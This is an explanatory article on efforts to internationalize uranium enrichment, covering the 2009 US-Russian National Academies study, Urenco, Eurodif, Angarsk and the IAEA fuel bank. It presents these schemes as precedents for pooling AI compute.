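# Internationalizing the nuclear fuel cycle as a model for pooled AI compute

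## Why countries tried to share uranium enrichment, and what the 2009 study proposed

Internationalizing the nuclear fuel cycle means putting the most sensitive steps in making and handling reactor fuel under the ownership or supervision of several countries, or of an international body, so that fewer countries build their own plants for those steps. Governments have discussed the idea since 1946 and occasionally acted on it. Their main worry is enrichment, which raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Writers on AI governance now cite the nuclear schemes as precedents for sharing compute, the specialized chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2008), a joint American and Russian study from the National Academies, examined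 the schemes in detail and was published as a book in 2009.

### From the mine to spent fuel

A mill turns uranium ore into yellowcake, a uranium oxide. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, so the enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies for a particular reactor. Spent fuel contains about 1 percent plutonium. Its owner can store the fuel, bury it, or send it for reprocessing, which separates the plutonium and uranium for reuse.

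Enriched uranium is classed as low-enriched uranium (LEU) if it contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and as highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it contains 20 percent or more. A bomb made with 20 percent enriched uranium is possible in theory but would need an impractically large mass of metal. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

Getting weapons-usable material is the greatest technical obstacle for a country that wants a bomb, since the knowledge needed for a crude design is fairly easy to get. Enrichment and reprocessing remove that obstacle, but fuel fabrication does not. South Korea, for example, makes its own fuel assemblies without enriching uranium, and the National Academies saw no cause for alarm in that.

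In the 1970s, most of the concern was about reprocessing. By 2008 more countries were showing interest in enrichment, and some of its features make it the harder problem. Highly enriched uranium suits the simplest bomb designs. A secret enrichment plant is also harder to find than a secret reprocessing plant; Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme came to light in 1991 because a defector described it. And because almost every reactor runs on enriched fuel, a government can plausibly present an enrichment plant as part of its electricity programme, and there is no fundamental technical difference between a civilian plant and a military one.

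### How much of the work reactor fuel already contains

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, gives the formula. Let F, P and W stand for the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails, and f, p and w for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Neither uranium nor uranium-235 disappears in the plant, so two balances hold:

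F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

The separative work S is then

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

S is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. The energy and capital an ideal plant needs are proportional to S, so the industry prices enrichment by the SWU. In MIT's example, at 100 dollars per SWU, the enrichment needed to produce 20 tonnes of 3 percent uranium costs 8.8 million dollars.

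The joint study calculates the feed and separative work needed to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its tails. The first stage turns about 220 kg of natural uranium into 33 kg at 3 percent. With unrounded masses, the formula gives 108.6 for the product, plus 1,067.8 for the tails, minus 1,062.6 for the feed, or 114 SWU. The second stage turns those 33 kg into 1 kg at 90 percent and requires 79 SWU by the same formula. The study repeats the calculation with 5 percent fuel as the intermediate product.

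| Stage | Uranium in | Uranium out | SWU | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 3 percent | about 220 kg | 33 kg | 114 | 59 percent |
| 3 to 90 percent | 33 kg | 1 kg | 79 | 41 percent |
| Natural to 5 percent | about 220 kg | 19 kg | 137 | 71 percent |
| 5 to 90 percent | 19 kg | 1 kg | 55 | 29 percent |

Enriching uranium from 0.7 to 3 percent takes more work than enriching it from 3 to 90 percent because the plant has to handle much more material. In the first stage it processes about 220 kg and discards some 185 kg, almost all of it uranium-238. Only 33 kg are left to process in the second stage. A country with a stock of 5 percent reactor fuel, in a form its enrichment plant can take, has therefore already done about seven tenths of the separative work for a bomb. The National Academies estimate that the plant would need about a quarter of the time to finish that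 it would need starting from natural uranium, which is slightly less than their own SWU figures imply.

The obstacle is even smaller than these numbers suggest. An enricher in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which uses more uranium but takes less work. Civilian plants are also far larger than a weapons program needs. A South Korean speaker at the study's workshop said his country needed 2 million SWU a year for 16 reactors of the most common type, while a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes fewer than 200 SWU.

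### A treaty that leaves enrichment open

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their records of nuclear material and inspects their sites to detect any diversion to weapons. In return, the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

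The treaty does not explicitly forbid states without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and the IAEA has said that the treaty permits both. A government can therefore build an enrichment plant lawfully, run it under inspection, stockpile LEU, and then withdraw from the treaty or break it, which specialists call breakout. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned that a state with a complete fuel cycle could probably make a weapon within months of deciding to.

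A ban on new enrichment plants would require some countries to give up enrichment, which the treaty allows, while countries with existing plants continued. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which have no nuclear weapons and are prominent in nuclear energy, have defended the IAEA's reading of the treaty. Sharing enrichment is attractive because it offers such countries something in exchange for restraint.

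International ownership is also the oldest idea in the field. Glaser's *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), a separate paper with the same title as the joint study, traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. The scientists who largely wrote that report, including Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspection could never be enough while national governments produced bomb material. They wanted an international organization to take over the dangerous activities. The Baruch Plan brought the idea to the United Nations the same year, but it failed as the Cold War set in.

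India revived the question in 1974 when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An IAEA study begun in 1975 found that regional fuel centres would have economic, environmental and security advantages over national ones. From 1977 the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which eventually included 66 countries, spent three years studying the technical options and suggested backup arrangements among suppliers and an international bank of enriched uranium. A 1978 US law provided for an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, but the United States took no steps to create it. The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply met from 1980 to 1987 but agreed on neither the principles of nuclear cooperation nor an emergency mechanism. An observer whom Glaser quotes had recognized by 1980 that the disputes were political and that technical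 ingenuity would not settle them.

### The joint study of 2008–2009

Several shocks revived the idea. Iran's enrichment programme came to light in late 2002, North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, and investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology. Meanwhile, governments were talking about a "nuclear renaissance" that would bring reactors, and perhaps enrichment plants, to many new countries.

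According to the study's preface, three proposals made in 2006 prompted the study. They came from ElBaradei, President Vladimir Putin of Russia and President George W. Bush of the United States, though two of them drew on earlier ideas. ElBaradei had proposed in 2003 that only plants under multinational control should process material usable in weapons, and Bush had set out many of the American steps in a 2004 speech. Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres in January 2006, and Bush's Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which was to bring supplier and customer states together, followed in February. All three plans sought to assure countries of reactor fuel so that they would have less reason to enrich their own uranium.

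The American and Russian academies each appointed a committee of seven. The members followed developments in their own countries, read the literature and agreed on joint findings. Their terms of reference described the work as a "first cut" at the subject. Both countries sell enrichment to others, and one Russian member worked for the fuel company TVEL. These interests are relevant to the study's recommendation that enrichment technology stay with those who already have it.

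The committees held a workshop at the IAEA in Vienna on 23 and 24 April 2007 to hear from possible customers. Speakers came from Argentina, Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Egypt, Indonesia and South Korea, in a personal capacity. Areg Galstyan of Armenia, which had no plans to enrich, welcomed international fuel centres. Pedro Raul Villagra-Delgado of Argentina saw no need for them because the market worked well, and added that a government intent on breaking the treaty would stay out of them. Ian Smith of Australia complained that the sponsors had left the countries with the most uranium out of the early talks. Despite these differences, the committees concluded that the speakers shared one position, that their countries would not agree to give up the right to enrich. Tariq Rauf of the IAEA said that a proposal would be "dead on arrival" if it required countries to give up that right.

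The 2009 study distinguished between multinational and international enrichment centres. A multinational centre is owned and managed under an arrangement among several countries, while an international centre belongs to, and answers to, a fully international organization such as the IAEA. All the shared enrichment enterprises of the time (Urenco, Eurodif and Russia's new centre at Angarsk) were multinational, even though Angarsk's official name includes the word "international". The committees judged multinational centres feasible because they already existed, but wrote that the feasibility of international ones had "yet to be established".

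Recommendation 3 is that Russia, the United States and other nations should work over the long term towards a global system with a few centres for the sensitive steps, above all enrichment and spent fuel management. Consortia of states or international organizations would own, operate and control the centres. Many countries could join and share the profits, but the technology would not spread beyond those that already had it.

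The committees expected that if nuclear power grew, it would become increasingly hard to keep a handful of nationally controlled plants as the world's only suppliers, though that might be desirable for security. Part-ownership would give other countries a share of the business and, the committees hoped, make the limits seem less unfair. It might also make a plant safer. A host state (the country where the plant stands) would face more serious political consequences for seizing something that many governments owned, and foreign staff working beside its experts might notice a secret project.

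The proviso about technology is the weak point, because partners would get dividends and a vote but not the knowledge of how to enrich uranium. The committees claimed only that this would be "somewhat more equitable" than the existing order, and they acknowledged that critics found the proposals unfair. They also saw that new entrants would be hard to persuade while the big suppliers kept their own plants under purely national control. ElBaradei wanted to bring every such plant under multinational control eventually. The committees thought this was probably many years off, and suggested that existing plants could start by admitting foreign investors.

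Glaser goes further on this point, estimating that plants already running, expanding, under construction or planned would meet at least 75 percent of enrichment demand over the following two decades, and possibly all of it. A scheme limited to new plants would therefore cover little of that demand. Converting existing plants would matter far more, but their owners had little incentive to hand over control, and Glaser found it hard to see how that would change. Recommendation 3 calls for the suppliers to act but does not really explain why they would.

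According to Finding 11, nobody could yet build a complete fuel cycle under international management, from fresh fuel to waste, so the system would have to grow piece by piece from existing elements. The committees concluded that governments should put in place what was feasible, such as guarantees of fuel supply, without waiting for the rest.

They wanted those guarantees ready before newcomers committed to reactors, because they expected many newcomers soon. According to Finding 1a, "many countries" without a nuclear power plant would probably start national programmes to build one by 2020. According to a footnote, such estimates rest on expressions of interest and are very uncertain. An American review cited in the study listed eleven countries as seriously considering nuclear power within ten years. By the end of 2020, only two of them, Belarus and Turkey, had begun building a plant.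 The United Arab Emirates, which the review had placed among the longer-term prospects, and Bangladesh, which it had not listed, had also started. Of these four, only Belarus and the Emirates had a reactor connected to the grid, and none had built an enrichment plant. The forecast is hard to call flatly false, because "start national programmes" might include setting up planning offices and doing feasibility studies, but it was far too high as a guide to how many new customers would need enriched uranium.

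## Enrichment plants owned by several countries: Urenco, Eurodif and Angarsk

The joint study's case for shared enrichment rested on three existing enterprises. Urenco has owners in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Eurodif ran a plant in France with money from several countries. Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, as the first centre in the network Putin had proposed. The table shows Urenco as it stood in 2026, and Eurodif and Angarsk as the National Academies described them in 2008.

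| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The British and Dutch states, one third each; two German utilities, one third together | French and foreign partners; a French-Iranian company held 25 percent | Russia, with a majority; Kazakhstan and Armenia |
| Who knows the technology? | The partner countries, through a jointly owned centrifuge maker | France | Russia |
| Who runs the plant? | Urenco, without access to the centrifuge design | French staff | Russian staff |
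| Who can stop a delivery? | The exporting country, by refusing a licence; Urenco itself | France | Russia, which has promised not to do so for political reasons |
| What does a member give up? | Commercial use of centrifuges outside the partnership | Access to the technology | Access to the technology, and any enrichment of its own while it is a member |

### Urenco's owners and governments

European countries built shared plants partly to depend less on the United States, which enriched uranium for the whole non-communist world in the 1960s and much of the 1970s. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that its capacity was oversubscribed, and the United States took no new orders until 1978. This made the projects the Europeans had already begun more urgent.

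Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop the gas centrifuge together. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 near the middle. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, a plant links many of them in cascades. The founders of Urenco wanted to pool this technology and sell the enriched uranium, whereas the 2006 proposals aimed to keep more countries from acquiring the technology.

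The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON own the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). The German state is a party to the treaty but holds no shares. Urenco has plants at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and has had a fourth in New Mexico since 2010. Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) reports an order book of 27.3 billion euros, up 28 percent in six months, with orders extending into the 2040s.

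*Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes two layers of control at Urenco. A board of directors runs the business, and above it a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises whatever the treaty covers, including safeguards, secrecy and the sale of shares. The committee decides only by consensus, so a shareholder who wanted Urenco to build a plant in a new country would have to persuade all three governments.

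Urenco's owners tried to sell the company in 2013. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt, and the German utilities had wanted to leave for over a decade. The Dutch government agreed to sell as well, but only if the three governments could still dismiss directors, strip shareholders of their votes and veto later sales. The other sellers and the interested buyers said these terms would put buyers off. The UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* said that any change of ownership needed the agreement of every shareholder and of the German government. Thirteen years later, the owners and their one-third shares are unchanged.

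Stopping a delivery takes far less agreement. In December 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that every export outside the European Union needs a licence, for which the receiving government must give formal assurances on civil use, physical protection and re-export. Urenco can also act alone. It stopped its supply dealings with Russia in February 2022, just after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the German government's answer to parliamentary questions, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026). The questioners quoted the environment ministry as saying that no law allowed it to force Urenco to stop. A customer's main protection is that Urenco enriches uranium in four countries, so one government's refusal need not stop supply from the others.

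### The Khan leak and black boxes

In the 1970s A. Q. Khan did research and development for Urenco as a contractor. He gained enough information and contacts there to build the supply line for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and he later formed a network that supplied weapons programmes in Libya, North Korea and Iran. Hibbs and Rengifo note that Iraqi agents also stole centrifuge technology from Urenco.

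In Finding 6 the committees called such leaks a "hidden danger" of shared centres, and they considered Khan's the most damaging. His case does not count strongly against shared ownership, because Pakistan owned no part of Urenco and a contractor could have stolen from a purely national laboratory in the same way. Khan also saw many different elements of the technology in his research post. The committees pointed out that the theft would have been much harder for someone working at a finished plant, among centrifuges that others had built and installed. Most plans for international centres offer foreign staff only that kind of job.

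Recommendation 6a calls for every new centre to have specific, stringent plans against leakage, which a small group of international experts should review before the centre is set up. If some of the staff come from countries without the technology, the plant should keep it in "black boxes", so that the staff can operate the centrifuges but cannot look inside them or learn how to make them.

Recommendation 6b sets two conditions for membership. Apart from the countries that supply the technology, a participant should not have an enrichment plant or be developing one, and it should be meeting its safeguards and non-proliferation obligations. These conditions reduce the risk that a member will steal the technology. They also exclude other countries that already enrich uranium, including those whose enrichment worries their neighbours, so such a centre can only prevent new national plants.

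Commercial plans already included black-box centrifuges when the committees wrote. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, which the three Urenco governments and France signed in 2005, Urenco and the French company Areva each took half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Orano now holds the French half. ETC took over Urenco's know-how, and it designs and makes the centrifuges for both owners. The owners run their plants without access to the technology inside the centrifuges. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which a 1992 treaty with the United States made possible, works the same way.

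Despite the black-box arrangement, Hibbs and Rengifo report that ETC has given some classified design information to American regulators, who needed it to judge whether the plant was safe, and to people building the centrifuges. The National Academies worried that staff might learn so much about running cascades efficiently, which a black box cannot hide, that they could help a weapons programme when they went home. The committees wanted agreed procedures for security clearances. As a precedent, they cited the IAEA's examination of nuclear weapon designs in Iraq and South Africa, which used inspectors from nuclear-weapon states who held clearances from those states.

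The American and French plants are also an easy test of black boxes. The companies adopted them there to protect trade secrets, and both host states already had nuclear weapons, so neither had much reason to steal a centrifuge design for a bomb. The committees cite a 2006 proposal by Forden and Thompson to use black boxes in plants with international staff. Some of the staff might work for governments with a much stronger motive to steal the design, and the commercial plants provide little evidence of how well black boxes would protect the design in that case.

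### Britain asks for help with submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help rebuild a fuel cycle for military reactors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) had said Britain was exploring the idea. The ministry promised to respect the NPT and Britain's 1995 moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons.

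The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* explains the likely reason. British submarine reactors run on weapon-grade uranium. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1962 and has relied on the United States for it since, but the United States ended production in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can make it.

The panel, a group of arms-control experts, then considers what the Treaty of Almelo allows. One option is to enrich uranium for submarine fuel at Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst. The treaty forbids the joint enterprises to make weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons or other explosives, but this does not rule out submarine fuel. The treaty also requires safeguards at the plant, but Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, has a voluntary agreement with the IAEA under which it could lawfully withdraw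 the military material afterwards. The panel thinks the partners would probably still refuse, because they created Urenco for commercial work.

The other option, which the panel considers more practical, is a separate British plant with ETC centrifuges. The treaty bars each partner from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but making fuel for the navy is not commercial. The plant would also fall outside the treaty's safeguards clause and its ban on weapons work, since that ban covers only the joint enterprises and the partners without nuclear weapons. On this reading, the only thing stopping Britain from using the shared technology to make material for bombs would be the moratorium, which it adopted voluntarily.

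The panel finds that neither the Joint Committee nor the equivalent committee under the Treaty of Cardiff has an explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member. But the treaty's supply guarantee does not cover a military plant. ETC is a company with shareholders, so the Netherlands, Germany or France could tell its representatives there to vote against selling centrifuges for such a plant. Formally that would be an internal company matter, so the public might learn very little about it.

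The Dutch government replied on the day of the announcement. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, foreign minister Berendsen (2026) told parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, so Urenco was obliged to cooperate. Berendsen added that Urenco's involvement was compatible with international law and that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies.

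The letter does not specify which provision creates the obligation, and the panel could not tell whether anyone had written down the British reservation at the time. If Berendsen is right, the partners gave up their say over British military use in 1970, but if the panel is right, they still have a say through ETC and the Dutch government has chosen not to use it. Either way, the Netherlands raised no objection, even though the Khan theft happened there and its parliament took two years to debate the Cardiff treaty.

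By July Germany had made no public statement. The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggests that the government may still have been working out its position or may have preferred to avoid a public discussion, which is easier when private utilities hold the shares. In March, before the request, the government had told the Bundestag that it supervises Urenco on non-proliferation together with its partners and leaves commercial decisions to the company. Centrifuges for a British military plant could count as either a non-proliferation matter or a commercial one. An older Bundestag paper, *Zukunft der Urananreicherungsanlage Gronau und der Urananreicherungsfirma Urenco*, says that Germany has far-reaching veto rights under the treaties, but the panel's analysis suggests that these would not cover a separate British plant.

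The panel considers a French objection extremely unlikely, because France's own plant uses ETC centrifuges to make LEU for naval reactors. It expects the British project to go ahead. Urenco's half-year results, published on 13 August, do not mention the request.

Urenco's rules have worked well against outsiders who want shares or centrifuges, but the founders wrote them to be much looser for a founding partner with nuclear weapons.

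### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif's foreign partners helped pay for a plant in France and expected guaranteed supplies of enriched uranium in return. France kept the technology to itself and provided all the operating staff. The partners remained free to develop enrichment at home.

In 1974 the shah of Iran lent France $1 billion to build the plant, in return for access to 10 percent of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had no interest in nuclear power and wanted its money back. The dispute went to court. The two sides settled in 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for its investment plus interest.

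Iran nevertheless remained an indirect shareholder through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. It had also changed its mind about nuclear power and now demanded enriched uranium. France replied that the supply contract had expired and that the settlement gave Iran no right to the plant's output. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

Iran concludes that owning part of a plant abroad does not secure a country's fuel. France answers that Iran asked for its money back, received it with interest, and could not then claim the uranium as well. The facts reported by the National Academies fit both accounts. Iran broke the arrangement first, so France did not simply take the money and keep the fuel. But Iran's complaint stands, because it was still a part-owner in 2008 and its shares gave it no right to anything the plant produced. The right to fuel came from a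 separate contract. Once that had lapsed, Iran had little to bargain with, because it had no staff in the plant and no knowledge of the technology.

Iran had similar trouble with other suppliers. Germany stopped building the Bushehr reactor after the revolution. Russia took over supplying the reactor's fuel, but held back the first deliveries for a long time while governments argued about Iran's enrichment programme.

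This history is relevant to the enrichment consortium that negotiators discussed with Iran in 2025 and 2026. A shared plant outside Iran would put the country back in the position it held at Eurodif, unless its partners offered it a firmer claim to the enriched uranium. If the plant were in Iran, the partners would bear the risk, because Iran could seize it. Black boxes would also protect the technology less than usual, since Iran has already used centrifuge technology that Khan stole. The committees' membership rules would have excluded Iran from a shared centre, because in 2008 it was building its own enrichment plant and the IAEA had found repeated violations of its safeguards agreement.

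### The pledge at Angarsk

Russia organized Angarsk much as France had organized Eurodif. Foreign governments own shares and can count on a supply of enriched uranium, while Russia holds the majority, operates the plant with its own staff and does not share the technology. Russia made two changes to the French model, each addressing a weakness in it.

The first is a promise, required by the Angarsk centre's charter, that every member except Russia will not develop enrichment. Eurodif never required this, and neither does Urenco, whose partners enrich uranium together. Finding 3a says the arrangement is for countries willing to refrain "as long as they participate in the center". A government that changed its mind could therefore leave, but it would do so without any knowledge of how to build a centrifuge.

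By June 2008 Kazakhstan and Armenia had made the commitment and joined. It is hard to know how much they gave up. Armenia had no plans to enrich uranium, so it gave up almost nothing by pledging, and the centre probably did not change its behaviour. A pledge like this will tend to attract countries that were never going to build an enrichment plant, so the number of members is a poor measure of success.

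The second change is that an agreement between the governments prohibits Russia from interrupting supply for political reasons. Russia argued that this made membership safer than an ordinary contract with a Russian enrichment company. The National Academies wrote that it remained to be seen how much confidence states would have in such agreements.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which reasons for withholding fuel are political. Suppliers and customers widely accept that a country must meet its non-proliferation obligations to receive reactor fuel, so Russia could hold back a delivery on those grounds without breaking its promise. The delay at Bushehr was hard to classify because Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement and also in a political dispute with the governments that wanted it to stop enriching. An Angarsk member in a similar dispute would have to rely on Russia's judgement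 of why the fuel had not arrived, unless it could get enriched uranium elsewhere. Russia later stored a separate reserve of LEU at Angarsk for that kind of emergency.

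## Guarantees and reserves against a cut-off of reactor fuel

Russia's reserve at Angarsk is one of several schemes, known as assurances of supply, that are open to countries that own no share of an enrichment plant. In these schemes, a government or an international body promises to provide reactor fuel if a supplier cuts a customer off for political reasons.

### Cut-offs since the 1970s

American policy did much to create the fear of a fuel cut-off. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission began to require customers to sign fixed contracts at least eight years before the first delivery. Orders rose sharply, and in 1974 the commission stopped accepting new ones and made some existing orders conditional on having enough capacity. Brazil, which had ordered reactors from the American company Westinghouse, broke off talks on a new nuclear agreement and turned to Germany for a complete fuel cycle,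 including enrichment. It did so partly because of the halt in new orders, but also because the United States had refused to sell it enrichment and reprocessing technology.

India's reactors at Tarapur ran on American LEU, and the United States kept supplying it after India's nuclear test in 1974. A 1978 US law banned such exports to countries other than the five recognized nuclear powers unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India warned that a cut-off would break the supply agreement and release it from its promise to use Tarapur's plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The United States avoided a confrontation by arranging for France to take over the supply. France later adopted the same export rule and stopped supplying the fuel, and China later did the same. Russia then supplied it, arguing that a safety exception allowed the sale.

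The National Academies noted that, despite these disputes, no power reactor had ever had to shut down for lack of fuel. India came close when it could not buy uranium on the world market and had to cut the output of some reactors sharply. A research reactor in Tehran did shut down for a time after Iran's 1979 revolution, when the United States stopped supplying its highly enriched uranium fuel.

A guarantee against political cut-offs would have covered few of these cases. The IAEA defined a political disruption as one unrelated to technical or commercial considerations, and it ruled out help for countries that had violated their safeguards. The closing of the order books was mainly a commercial matter, as was Westinghouse's refusal in the mid-1970s to deliver uranium it had promised at low prices, after the market price shot up. The committees classed the Tarapur dispute as a non-proliferation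 measure. They gave the treatment of Iran after the revolution as their example of a clearly political cut-off.

### The IAEA's design of 2007

In June 2007 ElBaradei presented a three-layer design to the IAEA's board of governors. It drew on a 2006 proposal by six governments that supply enrichment: France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A reactor operator whose fuel was cut off would rely first on the market. Many operators already have back-up contracts with other suppliers, and some keep a stock of fuel. South Korea planned to hold about a year's supply for its 20 reactors. Most operators hold much less, because a stock ties up money.

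If a government blocked a delivery and the market could not replace it, the customer would turn to guarantees from other suppliers, which could take two forms. In a virtual fuel bank, suppliers promise to deliver low-enriched uranium (LEU) when the IAEA asks, without setting any aside. With an enrichment bond, a supplier's government promises in advance not to stop its companies from delivering, which the companies cannot promise because they need export licences. Britain proposed the bond, and its own guarantee of supply took effect in March 2011, according to Rauf (2015) in *Arms Control Today*.

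The IAEA would release LEU from a physical fuel bank only if the market and the guarantees had both failed. To use the guarantees or the bank, a country would have to meet four conditions:

1. The interruption was political.
2. The country had a safeguards agreement in force for the material.
3. It was in good standing on safeguards, with no issue before the IAEA's board.
4. It met any other criteria the board set, such as accepting the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

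The supplier governments also discussed requiring that the country not be enriching uranium at the time. This condition would have tied the guarantee directly to its purpose, but many customers found it the hardest part to accept. The National Academies suggested a milder version, in which a country that promised not to enrich for, say, 10 or 20 years could also get cover against commercial interruptions and possibly against exorbitant prices.

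The board dropped the enrichment condition when it approved the IAEA's bank in December 2010. According to Rauf, a country can draw on the bank only if it has lost its supply and cannot replace it by any other means. It must also comply with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The board stressed that the bank would not limit any state's choices about its fuel cycle, so a country can build an enrichment plant and still draw on the bank.

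### The reserves that exist

Russia, the IAEA and the United States have each set up a physical reserve. The British guarantee has no stock behind it.

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA bank | American Assured Fuel Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 120 tonnes of LEU | 90 tonnes of LEU | About 230 tonnes of LEU |
| Who paid? | Russia | Donors, who pledged about $125 million plus €25 million | The United States, using surplus HEU |
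| Who can release the fuel? | The IAEA, though Russia has to deliver it | The IAEA's director general | The US government |
| In place since | 2010 | December 2019 | August 2011 |
| Ever used? | No known release | No request by August 2024 | No known release |

The IAEA bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organization, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise another $100 million. By May 2009 the United States had pledged $49.5 million, the European Union €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan offered a site at its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, but the talks on hosting the bank took nearly three and a half years. Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on the project until 2012, attributes the delay to both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's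 own demands. Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom and the French company Orano supplied the uranium, and the bank opened on 10 December 2019.

Countries that export nuclear material usually keep a right to approve its transfer to anyone else. The hardest argument was over whether supplier states could keep that right over uranium they sold to the bank, as some wanted. The IAEA's staff refused, because a supplier could then have blocked the deliveries the bank was meant to guarantee. They insisted on buying only from sellers who would accept the IAEA's conditions in place of their own. Under those conditions, the recipient may not enrich the uranium further, re-export it or reprocess the spent fuel without the IAEA's agreement. Rauf considers the full list of conditions tougher than any national export control.

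According to IAEA guidance, the director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. That is quicker and less political than a vote on every request. But the model supply agreement requires that the board not be considering any safeguards issue about the country. A government in a serious dispute with the suppliers may well have such an issue pending, and it would then lose access to the bank when it was most likely to need it.

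Suppliers also have some influence because the fuel has to cross their territory. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and its main route to the ocean is a several-thousand-kilometre railway through Russia to St Petersburg. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, agreed in 2015 to let the IAEA's cargoes through without interference, and China signed a transit agreement in 2017. Uranium from Angarsk also has to travel to St Petersburg, where Russia hands it to the IAEA. The IAEA can therefore legally release fuel from either site, but it needs a large supplier state to let the fuel through.

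Even then the customer would have uranium hexafluoride, which still has to be made into fuel assemblies, and the fabricator's government could block that work. Mohamed Shaker of Egypt asked the Vienna workshop whether a car owner would rather have guaranteed access to a petrol station or to an oil well. The Brazilian speaker, Leonam dos Santos Guimarães, said the United States had used the fuel supply for a Westinghouse reactor to put pressure on Brazil. He said the replacement had to come from Germany and was difficult to develop.

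The IAEA bank is also small. It holds 90 tonnes, which JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, equates with the fuel for one 1,100-megawatt reactor. Rauf counts this as three reloads, since operators replace only part of a reactor's fuel at a time, and compares it with the more than 380 reloads the market supplies each year. The bank could fuel a newcomer country's one or two reactors during a dispute lasting a few years. It would do little for South Korea, whose own planned stock was several times larger.

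Nobody had asked for fuel from the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The ten-year hosting agreement was signed in 2015, but Kazakhstan was still hosting the bank in May 2026. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that the country was also willing to take Iran's uranium enriched close to weapons grade, if Iran and the United States reached a deal. Even an unused reserve can be worthwhile, depending on whether it led some government to decide against an enrichment plant.

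### Would a guarantee change anyone's mind?

The National Academies found that new guarantees might change countries' incentives "only modestly", because the market already provided strong assurance (Finding 2d). Countries also had reasons to enrich that a fuel guarantee does not address: a share of the profits, national pride, and the wish to keep a weapons option for the future. Glaser similarly described fuel assurances as, for most countries, "a solution to a problem they do not face", noting that about 80 percent of nuclear energy came from countries that had their own enrichment plants or took part in a consortium.

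Matthew Bunn, a member of the American committee, sorted countries into groups at the workshop. Some had no interest in enrichment, and others, such as Australia and Brazil, were interested for reasons unrelated to security of supply. A few had used enrichment to pursue weapons. The rest were "on the fence", and a better guarantee might affect their internal debates. Robert Budnitz, another member, doubted that there were enough of these countries to matter. He said that if he persuaded all his friends to sign a pact against murder, the murder rate in his county would hardly change. He still thought the scheme was worth pursuing in case he was wrong.

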